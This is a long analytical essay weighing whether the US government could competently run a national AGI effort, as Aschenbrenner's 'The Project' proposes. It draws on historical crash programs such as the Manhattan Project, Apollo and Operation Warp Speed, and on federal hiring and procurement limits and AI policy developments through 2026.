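# Should the US government run AGI? The incompetence objection to Aschenbrenner's "The Project"

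## What is "The Project", and what does the incompetence objection say?

"The Project" is Leopold Aschenbrenner's name for a US government-led effort to build and control superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He predicted and argued for such an effort in *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, an essay he published in June 2024. He had worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and had just founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work that people do. Much of the essay is about how soon AGI will come, but its fourth chapter, *IV. The Project* (on the Situational Awareness website), is about who will be in charge when it does.

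Aschenbrenner argues that the federal government should run AGI development. At present, a few companies known as frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. The incompetence objection, a common reply to Aschenbrenner, is that the government would do their job badly because it lacks technical talent, decides slowly, and has procurement rules better suited to aircraft carriers than computing clusters. On this view, government control would make the work slower or worse run, and no safer. Other objections, such as that a government with superintelligence would hold too much power or that a crash program would provoke China, would apply even if the government were highly competent.

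### The forecast and its grounds

The chapter predicts that the mood in Washington will turn somber around 2026 or 2027, as AI starts to automate software engineering and someone produces a frightening demonstration, perhaps a model that helps novices make bioweapons. By some point between late 2026 and 2028, a government effort will be under way. The leading labs will have merged, more or less "voluntarily", Congress will have appropriated trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers will have moved to a secure site. Superintelligence will follow by 2030. Aschenbrenner's precedent for the timing is Covid. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects the response to AI to be as late, crude and large as the response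 to Covid.

Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge mostly because he classes superintelligence with nuclear weapons rather than with the internet. He thinks it will probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s and that a lead of months could decide a war, so he concludes that no chief executive or nonprofit board should command it. He argues that courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have long kept the government's military power in check, whereas the labs' special governance arrangements collapsed at their first test (presumably the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023).

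He also doubts that any company could protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from the full force of Chinese espionage. He says security alone is in some sense enough to require a government project. On safety, he expects a year in which someone has to make grave decisions on poor evidence. His example is deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because alignment measurements look doubtful, just as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks competing labs would struggle to give up any of their lead to be more careful, and that regulation would be too slow. He also argues that only a government can defend data centers against attack, assemble an alliance of democracies, or enforce a nonproliferation regime on everyone else.

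These grounds support two different arrangements. Protecting weights and guarding buildings calls for government *help*, perhaps a great deal of it. The arguments about command and about slowing down together support putting the government in charge, which is where its competence matters most.

### A prediction and a recommendation

*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, accurately reports that Aschenbrenner "both calls for and expects" a Manhattan Project for AGI. The call and the prediction need different evidence. He insists that his main claim is descriptive, that the government will take over whether anyone likes it or not. His normative claim is that, of the available options, The Project is "the only sane one."

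The incompetence objection applies only to the recommendation. A government can seize something and then run it badly, and Aschenbrenner expects its first moves to be "incredibly late and hamfisted." Officials might hold back if they knew their own weaknesses, but it would be odd to count on that. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that political incentives favor intervention, because once the danger is visible enough, people in power will want serious oversight and will drop their attachment to economic liberty to get it.

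Aschenbrenner argues that "if the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better," because it will take a couple of years to run a crash program on security, bring key officials up to speed and build a merged lab that functions. On this view, if the state is going to take charge anyway, its incompetence is a reason to start fixing it now.

The argument is good but limited. "Inevitable" is a strong word for a forecast that Aschenbrenner elsewhere hedges with "in some form," and preparing for the Project is different from starting it. Hiring technical staff or hardening data centers would be useful under almost any arrangement, but merging the labs two years early would, if the objectors are right, mean two extra years of bad management. Someone who makes the incompetence objection can therefore support the hiring and hardening while opposing an early merger.

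### Three forms of government involvement

How much of the government's incompetence would reach the project depends on what "government control" means in practice. There are at least three versions.

| Form | Who employs the researchers | Who decides what to build |
|---|---|---|
| State-run lab | The government | Government officials |
| Contractor model | Companies | The government, which directs and pays for the work |
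| Assisted private labs | Competing companies | The companies, subject to required security and oversight |

Aschenbrenner expects the government to work through private contractors. In *Situational Awareness*, he says The Project need not be literal nationalization "(though it might!)" and compares it to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He suggests that cloud providers, labs and the government might form a joint venture. A footnote notes that private firms help develop components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so his version would be unusually private by the standards of weapons of mass destruction. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes the chapter as a call for "the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history", which goes further than the text does.

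Still, the aerospace comparison is a little too reassuring. The Pentagon can make Boeing and Lockheed compete, but in Aschenbrenner's scenario the labs have merged. A single consortium with a single customer would lose the rivalry that makes contracting work tolerably well, and that rivalry is a large part of what critics think the government would destroy. The *Hamiltonian Journal*'s case for AGI mobilization stays closer to the contracting tradition. It is modeled on the partnership of 1940, when Roosevelt left Detroit's factories in private hands.

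In the chapter, Aschenbrenner gives little attention to private labs that receive government help. The closest alternative he considers is regulation, which he thinks might suit a slower technology. But The Project has to be better than government-assisted labs, which would keep their staff and speed while the government supplied some of the protection he says they lack.

### What Aschenbrenner concedes

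Aschenbrenner is "not confident that a government project would be competent" in the year of hard decisions he describes, but he thinks leaving superintelligence to startups is closer to "praying for the best" than people recognize. Near the end, he calls the project's competence perhaps the most important open variable and complains that hardly anyone has worked on how to organize it. In a footnote, he asks the Progress Studies community (writers and researchers who study why institutions advance or decay), "how will we make The Project effective?"

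A few people have since taken up parts of that question. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports twelve months' work on how to set up and secure a national effort, and warns that doing so "wouldn't be easy". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government has brought AGI development under its direct control, and proposes seven safety features to reduce the risks. So the dispute between Aschenbrenner and his critics is narrower than the tone on either side suggests, since both think the government might botch the project but disagree about whether the alternative is worse.

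### The objection in premises

Stated carefully, the incompetence objection runs:

1. Frontier AI work needs top technical talent, fast decisions and flexible buying.
2. The government is worse than the private labs at all three.
3. Government control would pass these weaknesses on to the project.
4. So a government project would be slower or worse run than private development, and no safer.

The claim about what frontier work needs is the hardest to dispute today, though it may not stay true as stated. Aschenbrenner's own firm has collected figures on how much research AI agents now do. *The Wiped-Out "AI Stock God" Writes a 167-Page Letter* (Xiaojing, 2026), a Tencent News article, reports that OpenAI has about eight agent workdays for every human one, up from 0.7 in May 2025. If that continues, a project might need fewer brilliant people. Or the few it did need might matter more than ever,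 which would make the government's hiring problem worse.

The claim that government is worse at hiring, deciding and buying is an empirical generalization. It is plausible on average, but an emergency program with the president's backing might not perform like a typical agency.

The claim that a government-controlled project would inherit the government's weaknesses is much easier to dispute, because it depends on the form of control. A state-run lab would inherit them almost automatically, since its researchers would be on the federal payroll and its chips would go through federal procurement (the government's process for buying goods and services). Under the contractor model, researchers would keep their employers and salaries, and the weaknesses would enter through contracts, approvals and security clearances. In assisted private labs, they would mostly be confined to security and oversight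 work.

The objection's claim that a government project would be "no safer" does not follow from its claim that the project would be "slower." Part of Aschenbrenner's case for government is that somebody must be *able* to go slower, by holding back a training run while researchers check a worrying result. A project that ran six months behind the labs might be safer if it used the time for tests, but not if it spent the time waiting for a contract to clear. If a foreign rival were close behind, the delay itself could be dangerous. The objection holds only if the government's weaknesses would damage safety work about as much as they damage speed, which its defenders rarely argue.

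This report compares the project this government would actually run with the labs as they are, including their competitors, investors and existing security. Comparing a typical federal agency with the best lab on its best day would unfairly favor the labs, while comparing a "sane chain of command" that does not yet exist with startups and all their actual faults would unfairly favor the government.

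### Who presses it

*The government has no business in AI*, an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, states the objection most bluntly, saying that government "should no more develop its own AI than it should build an operating system". *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*, from the technology trade association NetChoice, argues that private innovators change strategy overnight while Washington "moves at the pace of an entrenched committee."

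Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization through equity stakes or profit-sharing in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). He says markets are a discovery process in which many firms try many things, and their successes and failures show which ideas work. Under nationalization, officials would have to choose the firms and technical approaches themselves. Hiring better officials would not answer this objection, because even gifted ones would lack the information that competition produces. The objection is especially strong against merging the labs.

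But Thierer and NetChoice were writing about proposals for the government to take shares in AI companies, and a passive shareholding would cause little of the slowness they complain about. A company would not have to send its chip orders through the Pentagon just because the Treasury owned 5% of it. Their arguments about speed and discovery apply better to The Project than to those proposals.

The economist Tyler Cowen is harder to classify. His column for The Free Press, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (March 15, 2026), has a subtitle warning that America's enemies will not slow AI down even if its government does. In the closing passage, which also appeared in *The AI arms race* on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he recommends "tech accelerationism mixed with capitalism" together with "a prudent technocratic approach to military procurement", which leaves the government a role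 as a customer. A month earlier, on the podcast The Long Game, in *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), he had listed government, universities and nonprofits among the parts of the economy that are "hard to change rapidly", and said that startups can incorporate AI faster. He was talking about using AI rather than building it, so this supports the objection only by extension. He also writes in the column's closing passage that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI becomes "the bad guy", which is a worry about power rather than incompetence.

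### Where the forecast stands in December 2026

No merged project is publicly known to exist. The leading labs are still separate companies that compete fiercely, and as late as November 2 the journalist Spencer Ackerman was still demanding nationalization in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). Aschenbrenner's forecast has not failed, because its window runs to 2028, but the earliest date he gave has arrived without a merger.

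The US government has moved somewhat in Aschenbrenner's direction. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The White House has compared its Genesis Mission, a federal program for AI in science, to the Manhattan Project. The historian Adam Tooze rejects that comparison in *No, the AI Race Is Not Today's Manhattan Project* (2026), a column for Caixin, arguing that AI grew up in the private sector. The government came closest to compulsion in early 2026, when the Defense Department threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make businesses accept its contracts. *Fortune* speculated that this would have been "a sort of soft nationalization", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

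Since then, most of the political attention has gone to government stakes in AI companies. On June 5, 2026, President Trump told reporters about a concept in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). The size of the stakes was unsettled. In one version, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that would pay returns to households. In early July, Altman was reported to have suggested 5% from each leading company (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government...*).

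Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times that. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he proposes a one-time 50% tax that companies would pay in stock, with voting shares and board seats for the government. Fortune (2026) reported that the tax would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Sanders's office estimated the resulting fund's value at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Trump said of the plan that he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics.

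None of these proposals amounts to The Project. A 5% holding would give the public a dividend and leave every decision about training with the labs. The incompetence objection applies to Sanders's plan, because half the votes and board seats would give the government real power over what the labs do. But even he does not propose merging the companies or moving their researchers to a secure site.

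Aschenbrenner has become a prominent investor. Press coverage of his November 24, 2026 letter to clients focused on dates and money. The letter predicts "full-on superintelligence in 2028", as Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, and discloses that his fund lost 65% in the third quarter. Xiaojing adds that Anthropic is the fund's largest unlisted holding and that he expects the frontier labs' combined annualized revenue to pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The revenue forecast would be odd from someone who expected a state-run lab next year, but it fits a contractor model well enough, because the labs could still be owned by shareholders, as Boeing is.

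The new date makes his 2024 advice harder to follow. He wrote that the government would need a couple of years before the intelligence explosion to secure the labs, prepare its officials and get a merged lab working. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, those years have already begun.

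## What do the Manhattan Project and Apollo show about government competence?

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner uses the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb, as his model of how a government can start late and still finish an enormous technical job. The comparison runs through the whole chapter on The Project, which ends with "See you in the desert, friends." That chapter does not mention the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the Moon. Aschenbrenner brings up Apollo earlier, but only as a spending benchmark for computing clusters, noting that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of GDP in their peak years. He does not argue that Apollo shows what government can manage.

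### From the Uranium Committee to Groves

The Manhattan Project started badly. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which achieved little for two years. Enrico Fermi, who would later build the first reactor, waited months to receive $6,000 for his research (about $135,000 in today's money). Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, believed that official sluggishness delayed the work by at least a year. The British then concluded that a bomb was feasible, but the committee ignored their report for months. Its chairman, Lyman Briggs, had put the British papers in his safe, and the physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly over in August 1941 to find out why nobody had replied. Aschenbrenner dates the British conclusion to March 1941, which is a little early, since the final report is from July.

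The rescue also came from inside the government. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research office, took the matter to Roosevelt in October 1941, and the Army Corps of Engineers got the job the following year. Leslie Groves, a Corps officer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command on September 17, 1942. Within two days he approved the purchase of a site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and won the right to claim scarce materials ahead of almost every other war program. When his engineers could not get copper for their giant magnets, they borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. The first bomb test took place in July 1945, less than three years after Groves took over.

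Few officials ever get Groves's freedom to overspend. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a comparison for the Congressional Research Service, gives the original estimate as about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The project cost $2.2 billion through 1946, roughly fifteen times as much. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check while knowing almost nothing about the work. (The secrecy kept Congress out better than it kept Soviet spies out.)

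Groves spent much of the money pursuing several methods at once, because nobody knew which would work in time. Oak Ridge enriched uranium in several ways while Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium. This partly answers Thierer's worry that officials would have to pick the technical approach themselves, since Groves mostly funded every plausible approach instead of picking one. He could do so because there were only a handful of plausible routes to a bomb, and physicists could list them.

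### Who did the work

Private companies built and ran the Manhattan Project's plants. DuPont did so at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, while the government took the patents and the liability. At Oak Ridge, Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant and Tennessee Eastman, a Kodak subsidiary, ran the electromagnetic one, each for its costs plus a fixed fee. Even Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, operated under a contract with the University of California.

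The companies also used their own judgment. DuPont's engineers insisted on designing the Hanford reactors with room for about a third more fuel tubes than the physicists thought necessary, and some of the physicists resented the extra time this took. In September 1944 the first reactor unexpectedly lost power because a fission product was absorbing neutrons. Loading the spare tubes got it running again.

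Apollo used contractors on a larger scale. In the 1960s, NASA spent 80 to 90 percent of its budget on contracts, and by the middle of the decade about ten people outside the agency worked on its programs for every one on its payroll. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas built the three stages of the Saturn V rocket, and Grumman built the lunar lander. Stine puts Apollo's total cost at $19.4 billion, including $6.4 billion for the rockets, $3.7 billion for the command and service modules and $2.2 billion for the landers.

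NASA's engineers could have built much of the Apollo hardware themselves, and sometimes did. At the Marshall center in Alabama, Wernher von Braun's team made the first stages for the first two Saturn V flights before Boeing took over production. Engineers with that experience are hard for contractors to mislead. In 1965 General Samuel Phillips, Apollo's program director, led a review of North American's work on the capsule and the rocket's second stage, and told the company in detail how late, expensive and badly managed the work was.

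The review did not prevent the fire of January 1967, which killed three astronauts in a North American capsule during a ground test. NASA then flew no crews for more than 20 months while it redesigned the capsule, even though it was racing the Soviet Union. This is mixed evidence on whether a government could hold back a worrying training run. A public project did stop for safety during a race, but only after three deaths, and more than a year after its own managers had documented the contractor's sloppiness.

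Both programs count against the third premise of the incompetence objection, that government control would pass the government's weaknesses on to the project. Groves had enough backing to go around the War Department's procurement system without reforming it, and he hired companies that knew how to build chemical plants. But both programs also show that the contractor model needs someone on the government's side who can tell when the contractor is wrong.

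### What was different in 1942

The objection compares government with private labs, but in 1942 no company was trying to build an atomic bomb, and in 1961 none was going to the Moon. The two successes show that the government could carry out both projects, but not whether it could do so better than a private company.

AI has rich private labs, a mass market, and competing employers for any researcher who dislikes the new management. DuPont was content to earn a dollar and leave the bomb business after the war, but Anthropic's investors would not accept such terms. The existing labs help Aschenbrenner's case in one way, because The Project would inherit teams that already work, whereas Groves had to assemble his organization from scratch. But its managers would first have to avoid breaking those teams, and neither Groves nor NASA ever had to take over a thriving industry.

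The largest difference is money. With US GDP at roughly $30 trillion, 0.4% comes to $120 billion a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the capital spending that five companies plan for 2026:

| Company | Planned 2026 capital spending |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
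| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX (which includes xAI) | up to $88 billion |
| Total | up to $828 billion |

That is nearly seven times the Manhattan benchmark, and most of it is already spent. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion in spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter alone. At that rate, they would spend a Manhattan-sized annual budget in under eight weeks.

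The comparison is rough because the companies' totals include Amazon's warehouses, SpaceX's rockets, and many chips used to serve customers rather than train new models. Still, a Manhattan-sized program would be the larger effort only if less than about 15% of those totals went to frontier AI, which seems unlikely.

In 2020, Levin and Maas's *Roadmap to a Roadmap* could reasonably describe an AGI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project as "effectively beyond the means of the private sector", since no AI lab then had even multibillion-dollar annual funding. The paper also explains that money speeds up research only once a problem can be divided into parts that many people can work on at once, so spending 40% of GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935. When Groves took over the Manhattan Project, the science was ready but the money was missing. AI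 companies have evidently decided that the science of AI is ready, and they have funded the work themselves.

This removes the need for much of what the government contributed in 1942. Aschenbrenner's case does not depend on the 0.4% figure, since he expects Congress to appropriate trillions, and a merged project could pool chips now scattered among rivals. But the rest of his case has to depend on command, secrecy and protection, because industry is already mobilizing without The Project. The government might matter more as a funder if investors lost confidence. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five companies spent more than they took in during the third quarter.

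The private money would also make the government's job harder. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. On October 30, 2026, fears about AI spending helped take more than $1 trillion off the value of the Nasdaq 100 companies. An official who wanted to delay a training run by three months would have to consider the risk of a similar fall, which Groves did not have to do.

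### Would Apollo be the better model?

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that a national AGI program should copy Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They describe the Manhattan Project as secret, military and aimed at a single use, whereas Apollo was public and civilian and produced technologies with many uses. They think AGI will be a general-purpose technology, so the advantage will go to the country that applies it most widely. They also argue that secrecy would make the public suspicious of AGI, as the association with bombs made people suspicious of nuclear power, and that a contest of megaprojects would suit China, which is good at building power stations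 quickly.

Their program would spread AI through schools and small businesses and pursue specific civilian uses such as health care. It would fund safety and security work, a national data infrastructure, more electricity, and research outside the currently dominant approach. It would also include diplomacy to calm China. The program does not require merging the labs, so it is closer to assisted private labs than to The Project.

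This is an attractive argument about who should benefit from AI, but it has a problem as an argument about competence, because Apollo did not work that way. Apollo had other official aims, but its managers organized the work around the single goal of landing people on the Moon and bringing them back by the end of the decade. Stine thinks this clarity is part of what separates the Manhattan Project and Apollo from the federal energy research that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, which had "multiple, sometimes conflicting, goals" and had to produce things that would sell on the open market. The energy programs cost more in total than Apollo did ($118 billion over 35 years against $98 billion, in 2008 dollars), and people generally regard them as less successful. Chessen and Martell's program has seven objectives and a commercial market to serve, so it looks more like the energy programs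 than Apollo.

Gibbons (2026) argues more broadly in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. She finds them useful only for showing the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of a frontier lab can decide more or less alone to release a model that may eventually harm millions.

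In the American system, one person can order a nuclear launch, which weakens Aschenbrenner's contrast between the government's "sane chain of command" and random CEOs holding the nuclear button. Gibbons notes that some members of Congress want to restrict this authority and that most Americans are uncomfortable with it. She also points out that the harm from an AI model comes later, when people misuse it. Officials trained to control a weapon may not be good at judging when a general-purpose product is safe to release.

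### The failures

Critics of The Project can also cite history, some of it involving the same institutions. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) thinks the Manhattan model breaks down quickly when applied to AI. But he points out that the project lived on as the Atomic Energy Commission and eventually as part of the Department of Energy, and he believes some of the surviving structures could help with AI. The commission's postwar record is therefore a fair test of how long the Manhattan Project's competence lasted.

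One of its worst efforts was the nuclear-powered bomber. The commission and the Air Force pursued it for about 15 years and spent roughly $1 billion before President Kennedy cancelled it in March 1961. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 1963 that no aircraft had ever flown on nuclear power and that nobody had built a prototype airplane. General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, which developed the engines, were capable contractors, but that did not save the program because the commission and the Air Force kept changing their minds about whether they wanted an early test flight or a high-performance aircraft.

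The commission's record on civilian power is harder to judge. In an op-ed for The Hill, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, called it "a cautionary tale against nationalization." He was responding to a proposal that the government own AI infrastructure and let companies operate it, and he complained that the commission had put weapons ahead of electricity. It did, and until 1954 the law barred companies from owning reactors. An article in The National Interest (2025) praises the revised Atomic Energy Act that followed, which let private firms commercialize the technology under central federal oversight.

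These accounts make a reasonable case for something like assisted private labs. They are weaker evidence of incompetence, since an agency that builds bombs first because its political leaders want them is doing its job. Aschenbrenner accepts a similar order for AI, with civilian uses following "once the initial peril has passed". The commission's history shows that such periods can last longer than planned.

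The Space Launch System, NASA's large moon rocket, is the critics' best case because it did have a private rival. Congress ordered it in 2010 and wanted it ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022. NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first four missions would cost $4.1 billion to launch, including the crew capsule and ground systems. In 2023, auditors found that the booster and engine contracts alone were about $6 billion over budget and six years behind schedule. SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket for about $300 million, while NASA used its cost model to estimate that the agency's traditional methods might have cost as much as $4 billion.

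Falcon 9 is a much smaller rocket, so the comparison is not like-for-like. Both rockets also received government money. NASA paid Boeing and others their costs plus a fee for a design that Congress had largely dictated, whereas it paid SpaceX fixed sums for reaching milestones and let the company own the design. The comparison is therefore between two ways for the government to buy rockets, and the one that worked left more decisions to the company.

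Fixed prices don't guarantee success either. Boeing's Starliner capsule, which NASA bought on similar terms, had such trouble on its first crewed flight in 2024 that NASA brought it home empty and gave the two astronauts seats on a SpaceX capsule. NASA could do that because it had kept two suppliers, but Aschenbrenner's merged lab would leave the government without a second one.

### Choosing the examples

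Anyone can win this argument by choosing the cases. People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked, and a list of government crash programs drawn up on the day each one began would look much less impressive. It would include an earlier attempt at AI itself. Levin and Maas recall that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, in pursuit of what people would now call AGI, with very little idea of what that would involve. (A private lab would surely have failed at it in 1983 too.)

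The critics' list has the opposite bias. Auditors document government failures, while a company that wastes a billion dollars on a bad training run can usually keep quiet about it. The aircraft reactor and the Space Launch System also never had the wartime urgency that Aschenbrenner assumes. It is fair for him to look at emergencies, since The Project would be one, but he should include those that ended badly.

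Comparing programs within the same government avoids some of this. While the Atomic Energy Commission was failing to put a reactor in an airplane, it was working with the Navy to put one in a submarine. The *Nautilus* got under way on nuclear power in January 1955. The submarine succeeded partly because it could carry heavy shielding, which an airplane cannot. But the program also had a fixed purpose and one stubborn manager, Hyman Rickover, who held posts in both the Navy and the commission. His engineers knew reactors well enough to overrule Westinghouse, their main contractor. The Project would need officials who understand training runs well enough to overrule OpenAI or Anthropic correctly.

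## Could the US government hire, buy and move fast enough today?

Very few people who understand frontier training runs that well work for the US government, and it would struggle to hire more.

### Talent

Employees on the standard federal pay scale can earn at most about $197,000 in 2026, and an agency with special approval can pay roughly $253,000 for a critical post. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. His offer was extreme, but experienced researchers at the frontier labs commonly earn several times the federal maximum, including stock.

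Agencies have some faster alternatives to the normal hiring process, but these do little to raise pay. Agencies can hire for scarce skills without the usual ranking of applicants, and universities and nonprofits can lend them staff who keep their old salaries. In December 2025 the administration announced a US Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists on two-year terms, with salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year.

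Clearances are a separate obstacle. In 2025 a top-secret clearance for a contractor took about eight months on average, even leaving out the slowest tenth. Most civil service jobs and nearly all clearances also require citizenship. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38% of top AI researchers working at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Some have since become citizens, and a determined president could waive many of these requirements, since Groves employed Fermi while Fermi was still an Italian citizen. But employing the researchers through contractors would not avoid the problem, because Aschenbrenner wants to move them to a secure site whoever pays them.

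The closest thing the government has to a frontier AI team is a small testing center in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2025 its staff found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over computers the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them quickly.

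But the center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Meta's offer to Deitke would have funded the center for 25 years. In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The head of the parent institute has filled in since. The center has also stopped publishing its research. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026).

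The center could not supervise a merged lab today. The move could bring it more influence and money, though critics fear the move will politicize its findings. A House committee has also advanced a bill that would put the center into law and authorize funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

Britain has done much better. Its AI Security Institute, which began as a government task force in 2023, recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It built Inspect, a free model-testing toolkit that researchers elsewhere now use, and it tests leading models before release. It has advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000 (roughly $190,000), slightly below the American cap. So the pay scale can't fully explain the American center's troubles, and a larger budget and steadier leadership probably matter more.

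The British example is good evidence that a government can staff the oversight in assisted private labs, but much weaker evidence that one could staff a state-run lab with several hundred of the world's best researchers. The institute tests models instead of training them, and London salaries are lower than San Francisco's.

### Buying

An agency making a large purchase normally writes its requirements, invites bids, evaluates them and picks a winner. A losing bidder can then protest to Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has 100 days to rule, and work usually stops in the meantime. The Pentagon begins planning its budget about two years before it can spend the money. If Congress passes a stopgap instead of a full-year budget, agencies generally can't start new programs. In 2018 the GAO examined 129 weapons-related contracts and found that the time from inviting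 bids to awarding the contract ranged from under a month to over four years.

JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, was the government purchase most like those The Project would need to make. The Pentagon began planning it in 2017, before OpenAI had released its first GPT model, and chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. It awarded a replacement, split among four companies, in December 2022, one week after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

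Labs now release models every few months or faster. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. A single bid protest could therefore last longer than a model stays at the frontier.

Officials in a hurry can use "other transaction agreements", which let an agency pay for a prototype without following most procurement rules, and often move to production without a new competition. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, aims to sign such deals in 60 to 90 days. The Defense Production Act also lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', much as Groves did with scarce materials. It could move The Project to the front of Nvidia's queue, but it does not apply to the factories in Taiwan that make most of the chips.

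The objection is therefore right about normal procedures but too pessimistic about an emergency. A government determined enough to merge the labs would presumably buy their chips faster than it handled the JEDI contract. But faster contracts do not guarantee that what the government buys will work.

### Two software failures and a vaccine program

HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, opened on October 1, 2013, and only six people enrolled on the first day. The GAO found that commitments on its main contract had grown from $56 million to more than $209 million. The health department's inspector general later called the lack of clear leadership the most critical mistake, since nobody was responsible for the whole system. A small team that included engineers from technology companies got the site working within about two months. The government was short of technical talent,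 but the larger failure was management, which was fairly easy to fix once someone competent took charge.

The new ground-control system for GPS satellites had more persistent problems. Raytheon won the contract in 2010, and the Air Force expected to be using the system by about 2016. The Space Force accepted delivery in July 2025, by which time the cost had roughly doubled to nearly $8 billion. In 2015 the GAO blamed poor acquisition decisions and slow recognition of problems. Officials had sped up development to meet optimistic launch dates even as defects accumulated. Raytheon's engineering was weak, and both the company and the government managed the program poorly. Rules and requirements, including demanding ones for cybersecurity, made the problems worse.

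Private contractors wrote the software in both cases. This is awkward for anyone who thinks the contractor model answers the incompetence objection by itself.

Operation Warp Speed, the federal program to speed up Covid vaccines, is the best recent evidence that the government can move fast. It began in May 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccine that December. The government backed six candidates based on several technologies, paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which would work, and used the Defense Production Act to get companies scarce supplies. It signed many of the deals as other transaction agreements. Companies did most of the development and all of the large-scale manufacturing, although government scientists helped to design Moderna's vaccine. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but it did have an advance order of $1.95 billion for 100 million doses.

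The program also got around the hiring rules. Its scientific head, former GlaxoSmithKline executive Moncef Slaoui, worked as a contractor for $1, partly so that he could keep shares that federal ethics rules would have made him sell. Some senators reasonably objected. AI researchers who hold shares in their labs would raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

The government did worst at getting people vaccinated, the part it ran most directly. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by then.

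In October 2020, the Food and Drug Administration insisted on about two months of follow-up safety data for COVID-19 vaccines, despite White House resistance, which pushed any authorization past the presidential election. This is the most useful precedent for AI safety because a government agency slowed a crash program for a good technical reason. The FDA had its own scientists, and no company could sell a vaccine without its permission. CAISI, by contrast, has a tiny staff, and companies submit to its tests voluntarily.

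### What the contractor model leaves exposed

The main reply to the incompetence objection is that the labs would be contractors and keep their own pay scales and purchasing. This removes most of the trouble with federal pay and much of that with procurement, but the labs would still depend on the government for money and instructions.

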